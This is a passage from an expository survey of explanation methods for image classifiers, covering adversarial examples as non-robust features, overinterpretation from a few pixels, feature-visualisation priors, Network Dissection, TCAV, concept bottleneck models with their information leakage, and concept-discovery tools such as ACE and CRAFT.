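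Another of their cases involves a cue that people would not see. A simple program flagged manufacturing defects by comparing each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of good products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but the background also made an unexplained contribution. The researchers broke the explanation down by spatial frequency as well as location, and found that the background contribution came mainly from high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They then switched to a method of shrinking the pictures that smooths out this detail. The program then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the pictures were of better quality.

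No one could have pointed to this cue in a photograph, and the ordinary heatmap showed little sign of it. Yet any engineer can understand the short description "fine pixel-level noise". People can therefore name a feature they can't see, if someone measures the right thing. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every defect-detecting model it tested used the wrong cue at least some of the time.

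These are successes for explanation tools. In several of them, researchers found an unexpected cue, described it in ordinary words and confirmed it by changing the input.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The strongest evidence for predictive patterns that people can't see comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change patterns that help to predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the model.

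The researchers define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Human perception matters to these definitions only because the researchers limited the adversary to changes too small for people to notice.

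Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier, then chose a different class for each training picture. If the picture showed a dog, for example, they might choose "cat". They adjusted the pixels, within a tight limit, until the classifier labelled the picture "cat", and saved it with that label, although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on only these altered pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

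In one version, the researchers chose the new label at random. In the other, they applied a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs, and its second column is for a selection of ImageNet classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Selected ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
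| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new network learned something that ordinary photographs of cats contain and that the alteration had added to the dog photograph. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, learning those quirks would not have helped the new network with unaltered photographs.

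The fixed-rule result is more convincing, although the accuracy is lower. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a simplified example. Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by at most 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the visible feature still slightly predicts the label. With the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, so the visible feature predicts the wrong animal. A network that relied on what people can see would call ordinary dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. Since the network scored 43.7%, it must often have relied on something else.

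Other researchers repeated the experiments and objected to parts of the interpretation. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it also did well on ordinary test data. The wrong labels came from another model, whose errors carried information about what it had learned. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn the association from that label. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description, but they argue that in their own experiment only non-robust features could have passed from one network to the other in this way and still have helped on the test photographs.

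Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other models and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. The original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples were of one type. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, successfully repeated the relabelling experiment, then applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial pictures. After these changes, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while pictures designed to fool only one particular network went back to their original label 85.7% of the time. The weakest attacks often exploited the quirks of a single network, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive features. So fooling a model with a tiny alteration is not enough to show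 that it uses a hidden predictive pattern. The relabelling experiment is better evidence because it tests whether the pattern predicts anything.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked out most of a picture's pixels and left the rest unchanged, rather than adding anything as an attacker would to make an adversarial picture. Their program repeatedly removed the pixel whose loss reduced the classifier's confidence least, until only 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture remained, or about 50 scattered dots. An 18-layer network scored 94.8% on these remnants, compared with 95.2% on full pictures, and was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people who tried to classify remnants of this size got 19.2% right. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong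 evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

The result shows that the dots are sufficient for the classifier's answer. In a full picture, the classifier may rely on other cues instead, since several cues may each be enough alone, as in the toy example of the cat and the elephant. The dots were largely specific to one network. A second copy, which differed only in its random starting weights and training run, scored 25.8% on the dots chosen for the first.

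Carter and colleagues also claim that the dots are real statistical signals in the data, because a new network trained only on remnants reached 95.0% accuracy on remnants of the test pictures. This claim is less secure because the program used the original classifier's answer for each picture, including the test pictures, to choose which pixels to keep. The arrangement of the remaining dots could therefore have encoded that answer, and the new network may have learned to recognize it.

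On ImageNet, some of the surviving pixels showed things that people can name. The pixels left from a panda picture included bamboo, and those left from pictures of a traffic light and a street sign consisted of sky. These are background shortcuts, like the grass around a cow. The CIFAR-10 dots are better candidates for features that no short phrase describes.

### Do human priors hide what a model uses?

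Ilyas and colleagues draw a conclusion about explanations from their results. They don't set it out formally, but the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label. A tail or a pair of ears gets no special treatment.
2. Ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot perceive.
3. Classifiers trained in the usual way come to use these patterns.
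4. Some explanation methods build in a prior, which is an assumption about what a sensible explanation looks like, such as smoothness or resemblance to a photograph.
5. Such a method will suppress patterns that do not fit the assumption, even when the classifier uses them.

They conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Fixing this would require changing how models are trained. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that if a classifier relies on nonsensical dots, a faithful explanation should show the dots. They add that a method biased toward sensible-looking regions may persuade users that the model works as intended.

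The relabelling experiment supports the second step well. It also supports the third, since the new network learned the invisible patterns even when visible ones were available. Both this experiment and the one with the dots show that invisible patterns can be enough for many correct answers. But neither measures how much accuracy an ordinary classifier would lose on ordinary photographs with only those patterns removed, so the amount of reliance remains uncertain.

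The steps also don't fully support the conclusion, because faithfulness is a matter of degree. A heatmap over a source tag was meaningful and correct, even though the classifier no doubt used other information too. A prior misleads people when the explanation doesn't indicate that it has left anything out. If a method reported how much it left unexplained, people would at least know that something was missing.

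In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes that some non-robust features are artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Critics had treated these features as noise, while defenders had treated them as real properties of the data. An artefact can be misleading and still be useful for prediction. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Someone who doesn't know the cause will misinterpret the drop, but someone who does can use it to estimate the train's speed.

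Buckner leaves open whether non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds see real colours on a feather that people can't, and networks might similarly detect real patterns that people can't. One test he suggests is to apply many different learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one method.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect ran such a test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, although they did not present it that way. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one that kept mainly the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and one that kept mainly robust features. They then trained models on each version by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and learned by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in missing patches or removing noise. For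 each method, they divided the accuracy with the reduced pictures by the accuracy with the originals. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The original 2019 results, which used only ordinary labelled training, correspond to almost equal ratios of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

Whether a model picks up the invisible patterns therefore seems to depend on how it learns, which fits Buckner's proposal fairly well. But an explanation that leaves out patterns the classifier relies on is still inadequate, even if those patterns are artefacts. Whether a pattern is an artefact matters a great deal to a scientist who hopes to learn about dogs from a dog classifier, but much less to someone who wants to know why the classifier answered "dog".

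The result has two further limits. All these experiments used image models, many of them trained on small pictures, so they are weak evidence about language models. People may also be better at seeing these patterns than the argument assumes. Buckner describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would choose. However, some of the methods used to make the images produce changes that people can easily see.

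### How feature visualisation removes noise

The "floppy ear" label from the Labrador example came from feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts random noise until one unit is as active as possible. In a survey of the technique, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show that, without further constraints, the program produced a "rubbish example" for the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet. People can't recognise a pepper in the image.

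Researchers responded by adding constraints. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) discusses how to avoid high-frequency artefacts. A common constraint is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. In the simplest version, the program adds up the squared differences, multiplies the total by a weight, and subtracts the result from the unit's activation.

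A strip of five pixels shows the effect. If the pixels alternate between dark and light, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the squared differences between neighbors add up to 4. If they brighten gradually, with values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, the total is 0.25. Suppose the unit's activation is 10 for the alternating strip and 8 for the gradual one, and the penalty's weight is 1. After the penalty, the alternating strip scores 6 and the gradual strip 7.75, so the program returns the gradual strip even though the unit responds more strongly to the alternating one.

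Other constraints have a similar result. The program can blur the picture between steps, or shift it slightly each time so that only patterns that survive the shift can build up. The strongest constraint is to have a second network, trained to produce realistic images, draw the picture, and to let the program adjust only that network's input. The picture then tends to look like a photograph whatever the unit responds to.

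The pictures do show something the unit responds to, such as the gradual strip in the example or a floppy ear. Constraints are also useful, because an unconstrained search can produce an image unlike any photograph the network will ever process, and such an image may be a poor guide to what the unit does in practice. But if the unit also responds to fine patterns in real fur, the same constraints remove the evidence. The finished picture looks equally clean either way, so a person who sees an ear in it can't tell whether the unit also responds to those patterns.

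The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to give another answer. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* that these are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, since both alter an input to obtain a different output. "The bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher" seems like an explanation because people understand what changed, while a faint speckle that changes a model's label for an image from "dog" to "cat" does not. A method that searches only for changes people understand will return one when it can, even if the model is much more sensitive to the speckle.

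### Removing a cue from the model or only from the picture

Another response is to stop the model from using invisible cues. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, tried this with a classifier that distinguishes photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. Generated faces differ from real ones in their high-frequency detail, which people hardly notice. The classifier was 99.97% accurate, but its heatmaps covered almost the whole face and did not show people what was wrong with the face.

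The researchers passed all the pictures through a bilateral filter, the same kind of edge-preserving smoothing that Burgert and colleagues used to suppress texture, and trained a new classifier on the results. The new classifier was 98.57% accurate, and its heatmaps concentrated on things such as odd teeth and mismatched earrings. The original classifier's accuracy fell to 50% on the filtered pictures, no better than guessing, which shows that it had depended heavily on something the filter removed.

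To check the heatmaps, the researchers deleted the 20% of pixels that the original classifier's heatmap ranked as most important. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but it fell to the level of guessing when they deleted 20% of pixels at random. The cue was spread over the whole picture, so it survived concentrated damage but not scattered damage. A heatmap can only mark locations, so it could not show a cue like this. For the new classifier, deleting the top 20% did reduce accuracy almost to guessing.

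The researchers also showed 84 people pairs of heatmaps for the same fake faces and asked which was closer to their own idea of why the image was fake. The new classifier's heatmaps received 71% of the votes. The votes show which explanations people found more plausible, but not which better described how a given model worked, because the two heatmaps in each pair came from different models.

The new heatmaps are a reasonable guide to the new classifier, because it learned from filtered pictures. They would be badly wrong as an explanation of the original classifier. They would suggest that it relied on teeth and earrings when it mostly used fine detail across the whole image, and "odd teeth" would then be an imposed category. The heatmaps are therefore a reasonable guide to the model people use only if that model has the filter too.

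Kauffmann and colleagues placed their filter correctly by this standard. After finding that the defect detector depended on high frequencies, they added a blur to its input. Before this change, switching to smoother pictures lowered the detector's combined score for finding defects and avoiding false alarms from 0.92 to 0.80. With the blur, the same switch lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.93. In feature visualisation, by contrast, the smoothing affects only the picture that people look at, and the network goes on using whatever it used before.

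Removing a cue from a model can lower its accuracy, and the removal can fail. The face classifier lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and it could still use visible flaws, which might not be available in another task. It can also be hard to tell whether the cue has gone. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and networks trained on it resisted adversarial changes fairly well in their tests. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, such a network was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the training pictures still contained non-robust features. Training directly on adversarial examples is also only a partial solution, because Carter and colleagues found that a network trained to resist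 adversarial changes still gave confident answers from a few meaningless dots.

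## Explanations built from a fixed list of concepts

In feature visualisation, a person decides what the resulting picture shows. Other methods start with a list of concepts and a set of pictures that people have labelled with those concepts, and a program works out which part of the network matches which label. This makes the naming automatic and repeatable, but the program can only use names from the list, and the matches depend on which pictures are in the set.

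### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this approach to name individual units in image networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

A program runs every picture through the network and sets a threshold for each unit that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above the threshold form the unit's active region, M. The program compares M with the region L that carries a given label, using a measure called intersection over union, which it computes over the whole collection:

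IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, L or both)

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 2,000, and 500 pixels are in both. The union is then 2,500 pixels, and the IoU is 500 / 2,500, or 0.2. The unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If the active and labelled regions each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77. But high scores are often impossible because the active region is so small. For a concept that fills 5% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only inside the labelled region can score at most about 0.1. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in a ResNet, which Bau and colleagues rated the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04. It adds that the overlap doesn't show whether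 a unit plays the concept's role in the network, or whether removing it would change how the network handles the concept.

However, the labels do reflect something about how the network AlexNet arranges its information. Bau and colleagues replaced each of the 256 units in one of its layers with a random mixture of all of them. The mixing is a rotation, so it loses no information, and a network that undoes it gives exactly the same answers. If almost any direction in the activations matched some concept, the mixtures would have matched about as many concepts as the original units, but they matched 80% fewer.

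The experimenters also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. They counted only units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns. One unit in a middle layer was automatically labeled "crosswalk", while a person had labeled it "horizontal lines".

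### When the list lacks the right word

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit would score badly if it matched a human concept missing from Broden, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats the warning. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let a program combine the list's labels with "and", "or" and "not". The original method had named one unit of a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A combined description covering bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, but not football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was much too narrow.

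Across the layer, combining up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things. The program described one unit as "cradle or bus or fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the program could not include them in its description. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the units' behaviour remains unexplained, and that concepts missing from Broden may account for some of it.

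Here the missing concept was an ordinary human one, which a person supplied after looking at the pictures. A short word list can therefore produce strange explanations even when the distinction the network makes is easy to describe.

Units that are easy to name don't necessarily help the model. In the scene classifier, units with better-fitting descriptions tended to be active when the model was right (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite, a correlation of −0.60, in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Many of its easily described units responded to shortcuts. One favoured the answer "contradiction" when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not.

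### Testing a concept direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method behind the earlier example of stripes and zebras. TCAV doesn't require a concept to occupy a single unit. A linear classifier learns to separate one layer's activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

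If h is the part of the network that turns a zebra picture's activations a into the zebra score, the score's rate of change along v is

S = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is above zero. It counts only the sign of S, so a tiny effect on every picture gives the same score as a large one.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction.

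The method has had some successes. It linked red to fire engines and, with only 30 pictures per concept, arms to dumbbells. In the experiment with captions printed under the pictures, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures whose captions were wrong at different rates, then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy each network lost. The concept scores closely followed these results. In a model that grades eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a high score for mild disease, although doctors associate it with a more serious grade. The model often overrated the severity of mild cases, so the explanation was consistent with a known error.

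### How texture can pass for shape

A small example shows how TCAV can still credit the wrong concept. Suppose a layer's activations are two numbers, random noise and t, which is 1 for a furry surface and −1 for a smooth one. The network's score for "cat" is 3t. Nothing in the layer records shape.

A researcher wants to test the concept "cat-shaped". In 95% of the example pictures, cat-shaped things are furry and other things are smooth. The concept classifier's only inputs are t and the noise, so it learns to answer "cat-shaped" whenever t is 1. It is right 95% of the time, which looks excellent. Apart from small sampling errors, its concept vector is the direction of t, or (1, 0).

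The cat score rises by 3 for each unit of t and does not change with the noise, so ∇h is (3, 0). S is therefore 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3 for every picture of a cat, and the TCAV score is 1.0, the highest possible. But changing the animal's outline without changing its fur leaves both t and the output the same. The high score for "shape" therefore reflects the effect of texture, which makes "shape" a proxy concept here.

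Comparing the "shape" direction with random concepts does not reveal the mistake. A random direction points towards higher t about half the time and lower t the other half, so its score in this network is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.5. The "shape" direction scores 1.0 in every run because each new sample of pictures contains the same correlation. The test correctly shows that the direction is not random, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents shape or texture, and more runs only make the result look more certain.

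Better example pictures reveal the problem. If half of the cat-shaped things are smooth and half of the other things are furry, t no longer predicts shape, and the concept classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. A new classifier trained on these pictures would do no better, because the layer contains no information about shape.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced a similar error in a trained network. They generated pictures of simple coloured and patterned shapes, and in one version of the training data only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and triangles, but "red" also received a high TCAV score. The network missed none of the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably did not use colour. When every combination of colour, shape and pattern was equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle"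 scored highly across several layers.

The original TCAV experiments had already shown that a concept vector can reflect more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the three pictures closest to the vector showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs used to create it included suits.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts, since two that point in nearly the same direction cannot give separate evidence. They also recommend testing several layers. In a ResNet-50, the vector for "striped" seemed to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Across 16 concepts and six classes, results from different layers conflicted completely in only 2.1% of cases, but considerably in 14%.

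Another remedy is to change the concept in the picture instead of moving the activations. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to alter photographs of people a classifier had labelled young. Adding glasses did not change the label for either of two people, but giving one of them, a man, grey hair changed his. This tests the concept more directly, if the generator changes nothing else that matters. The full method also needs a diagram of how the concepts affect one another, such as age causing grey hair, and the directions of those effects came from a language model.

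### One model, two sets of examples

In the cat example, the explanation was wrong because of the pictures that defined the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of pictures matters in practice. They explained the same scene classifier twice, once with the ADE20k part of Broden (19,733 pictures) and once with the Pascal part (10,103 pictures).

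One simple method predicts the classifier's answers from labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the concepts came from ADE20k, and by plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on which collection it used. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A unit can respond to two unrelated things, but that probably doesn't explain most of these differences, because the name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other.

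For TCAV, the researchers compared 32 pairs of concept vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was only about 0.08, although the concept classifiers performed well on both collections. The two vectors in a pair may still represent the same concept, because activations have hundreds of dimensions and two classifiers can separate the same pictures well by combining different dimensions. But a TCAV score depends on the vector's direction, so two vectors for "ceiling" could lead to opposite conclusions about the model.

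Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the model's training data. Few image collections have the necessary labels, so some later methods use another model to supply them. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes models that get their concept scores from CLIP, which compares a picture with a word. The tool that proposes 25 concepts for each class also uses an image-and-text model to locate them. This lets researchers use pictures like those the model learned from, but the other model's mistakes carry over into the labels, and CLIP is known to match pictures partly by the writing in them.

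The negative examples also matter. Nicolson and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier with concepts that dermatologists use. The concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random pictures, and 60–75% accurate when the negatives were pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature. But with the expert-marked negatives, opposites such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels had unusually similar vectors, probably because they shared the same negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though irregular features raised the score for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and the results were similar in most layers.

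### Concepts that are harder than the answer

Explaining the prediction "bathroom" with the concepts "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the model first detects those objects and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if the objects are harder to recognise than the room. They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the activations of a standard network and scored them on a scale adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a similar comparison, the median was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. The top five concepts in the explanation of "bathroom" were all harder to learn than "bathroom".

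Several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer, which weakens the argument. A model with poor detectors for toilets, showers and bathtubs might still recognise bathrooms well by combining them. The concept classifiers were also linear and had far fewer examples to learn from than the scene classifier. Still, a concept that nobody can recover well from the activations is a poor candidate for an explanation. In the melanoma study, TCAV scores looked much the same whether or not the concept classifiers were accurate, which is a practical reason to check their accuracy.

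Long explanations are also hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues had 125 people mark which concepts were present in a picture and then guess which of four classes the model had chosen. People recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had eight, 61.0% when it had 16, and 56.8% when it had 32. They guessed the model's answer correctly about 64% of the time with all three lengths, compared with 60% for people who saw only example pictures from each class. When it came to length, 82% preferred explanations with eight, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The proposed maximum of 32 is therefore based mainly on preference, since the recognition task did not include longer lists. The newer tool uses 25 concepts per class, which is within the limit, while Network Dissection draws on all 1,197.

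A short list makes it more likely that the right concept is missing, so what helps the reader may make the explanation less faithful.

### What examples can and cannot define

The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, traces these problems to defining concepts by examples. A concept has an extension, which is everything that falls under it, and a meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Concept methods use only a small part of the extension, and many meanings can fit the same few pictures. In the toy network, "cat-shaped" and "furry" fitted 95% of the pictures equally well.

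Räz applies two older philosophical arguments. According to the "bad lot" argument, the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one isn't on it, which is a direct problem for Network Dissection. Letting people inspect the active regions removes the limit on vocabulary but raises the problem of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's "indeterminacy of reference", because the same region can fit several descriptions. For example, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

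Räz regards the methods for identifying a network's concepts as unreliable, but still thinks networks can learn relations between concepts. Räz's evidence includes a study in which a scene classifier, trained without aeroplane labels, seemed to have learned to detect aeroplanes because they helped it recognise both airfields and hangars.

Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses, such as TCAV and feature visualisation, and trusting a concept more if both find it. Agreement between TCAV and Network Dissection would be weaker evidence if both used the same labelled pictures, because a correlation in those pictures could mislead both. Räz also recommends using artificial data in which the intermediate concepts are known, like the coloured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues used. The aeroplane example shows that it is hard to choose between human descriptions, but it doesn't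 show that none of them fits, because "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" is itself a good human description.

### Models that must answer through concepts

All the methods so far look for human concepts in a network that was free to learn others. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the concepts into the network. The first stage of a concept bottleneck model predicts a score for each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space" for a knee X-ray. The second stage predicts how severe the arthritis is from these scores alone, so an explanation based on those scores should be faithful by design.

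Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower average error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. That bottleneck model got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while linear classifiers trained on an ordinary network's activations got 9.3% wrong. Training a model on concepts therefore seems to match those concepts much better than looking for them in an ordinary network afterwards.

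A radiologist can also correct a concept score and see how the grade changes. In simulations, correcting some of the scores improved accuracy considerably. This is strong evidence that the second stage depends on the scores, but it doesn't show that a score for bone spurs represents only bone spurs.

### Information that leaks through the scores

A concept score is usually a number, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a model gives the concept "spotted wings" a score of 0.91 for one bird species and 0.97 for another. Both scores mean "yes", but the second stage can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart, an effect researchers call leakage.

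*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "4" and "5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", which couldn't help with the task. Yet the model did better with graded concept scores than with yes-or-no values, so the graded scores carried information about the digits beyond whether they were 4s or 5s.

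Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured leakage on the knee X-rays by giving each model a single concept. They compared three ways of training. Joint training adjusts both stages together. Sequential training trains the first stage, then trains the second on the first stage's predicted scores. Independent training trains the second stage on the true concept values. The table gives the average error in the grade, with the single-concept results averaged over the ten concepts.

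| | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one predicted concept was far more useful for predicting the grade than the true value of that concept, and almost as useful as all ten predicted concepts together. The predicted value must have carried other information about the grade. An explanation based on "bone spurs" would then describe an imposed category, or at best a small part of what the model used.

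Heatmaps also suggested that the models were predicting concepts from the wrong parts of the image. For "wing pattern", the important pixels covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues found this even with independent training, though they caution that heatmap methods may not suit these models. The labels may be partly responsible. Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes by species, so every crow in the training data was labelled as having black wings, whatever its photograph showed. A model could therefore predict wing colour from anything that identified a crow. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation, finding that bottleneck models can learn to use the right parts of a picture when the labels are accurate and the concepts don't always occur together.

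### Closing the leak

One remedy for leakage is to round every concept score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. A model with graded scores was still highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But averaging several graded predictions let information leak again. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that yes-or-no values may not eliminate leakage, and that making the concept scores uncorrelated doesn't either, because one score can still encode several concepts.

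An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns to predict each concept from an internal representation, so the representation must contain the concept but can also contain other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also training the model to predict the representation from the concept. If the representation for "spotted wings" also varied with the species, the concept alone could not predict it, and training would discourage the variation.

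Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy, especially when the list of concepts is incomplete, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favour of leakage. Independent training prevents the second stage from learning a hidden code, because that stage learns only from true concept values. In Koh and colleagues' tests on the bird photographs, independent training led to 24.0% of the birds being misidentified, compared with 19.9% for joint training.

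## Concepts discovered without labels, and how much they explain

Methods like TCAV can only test concepts that a person has already thought of and illustrated with examples, as Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They wrote ACE, a program that looks for concepts itself. Later methods do this in other ways, also without a word list. But a person or another model still has to name the concepts, and researchers tend to prefer methods whose output makes sense to people.

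### Three ways to find concepts

To explain the class "police van", ACE takes about 50 pictures of police vans and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces vary in size. It resizes every piece to fill the classifier's input and records the activations. A clustering program groups pieces with similar activations, and ACE drops the pieces that fit their group worst. Each group then counts as a concept, and ACE ranks the concepts by importance using their TCAV scores.

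For police vans, the important groups included tyres and the police lettering. For basketball, the top group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. A person listing concepts for basketball might well have left jerseys out.

These groups affect the classifier's answers. When the researchers removed the top five groups from pictures that the classifier had gotten right, it got more than 80% of those pictures wrong. They also scattered pieces from a class's top four groups at random over a blank background, and for 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time.

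CRAFT, a method from 2023, uses matrix factorisation instead of clustering. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. The activations form a table A, with a row for each picture and a column for each channel. CRAFT looks for two smaller tables, Z and D, that contain no negative numbers and make the difference between A and ZDᵀ as small as possible. Each column of D is a concept, and each row of Z records how much of each concept a picture contains.

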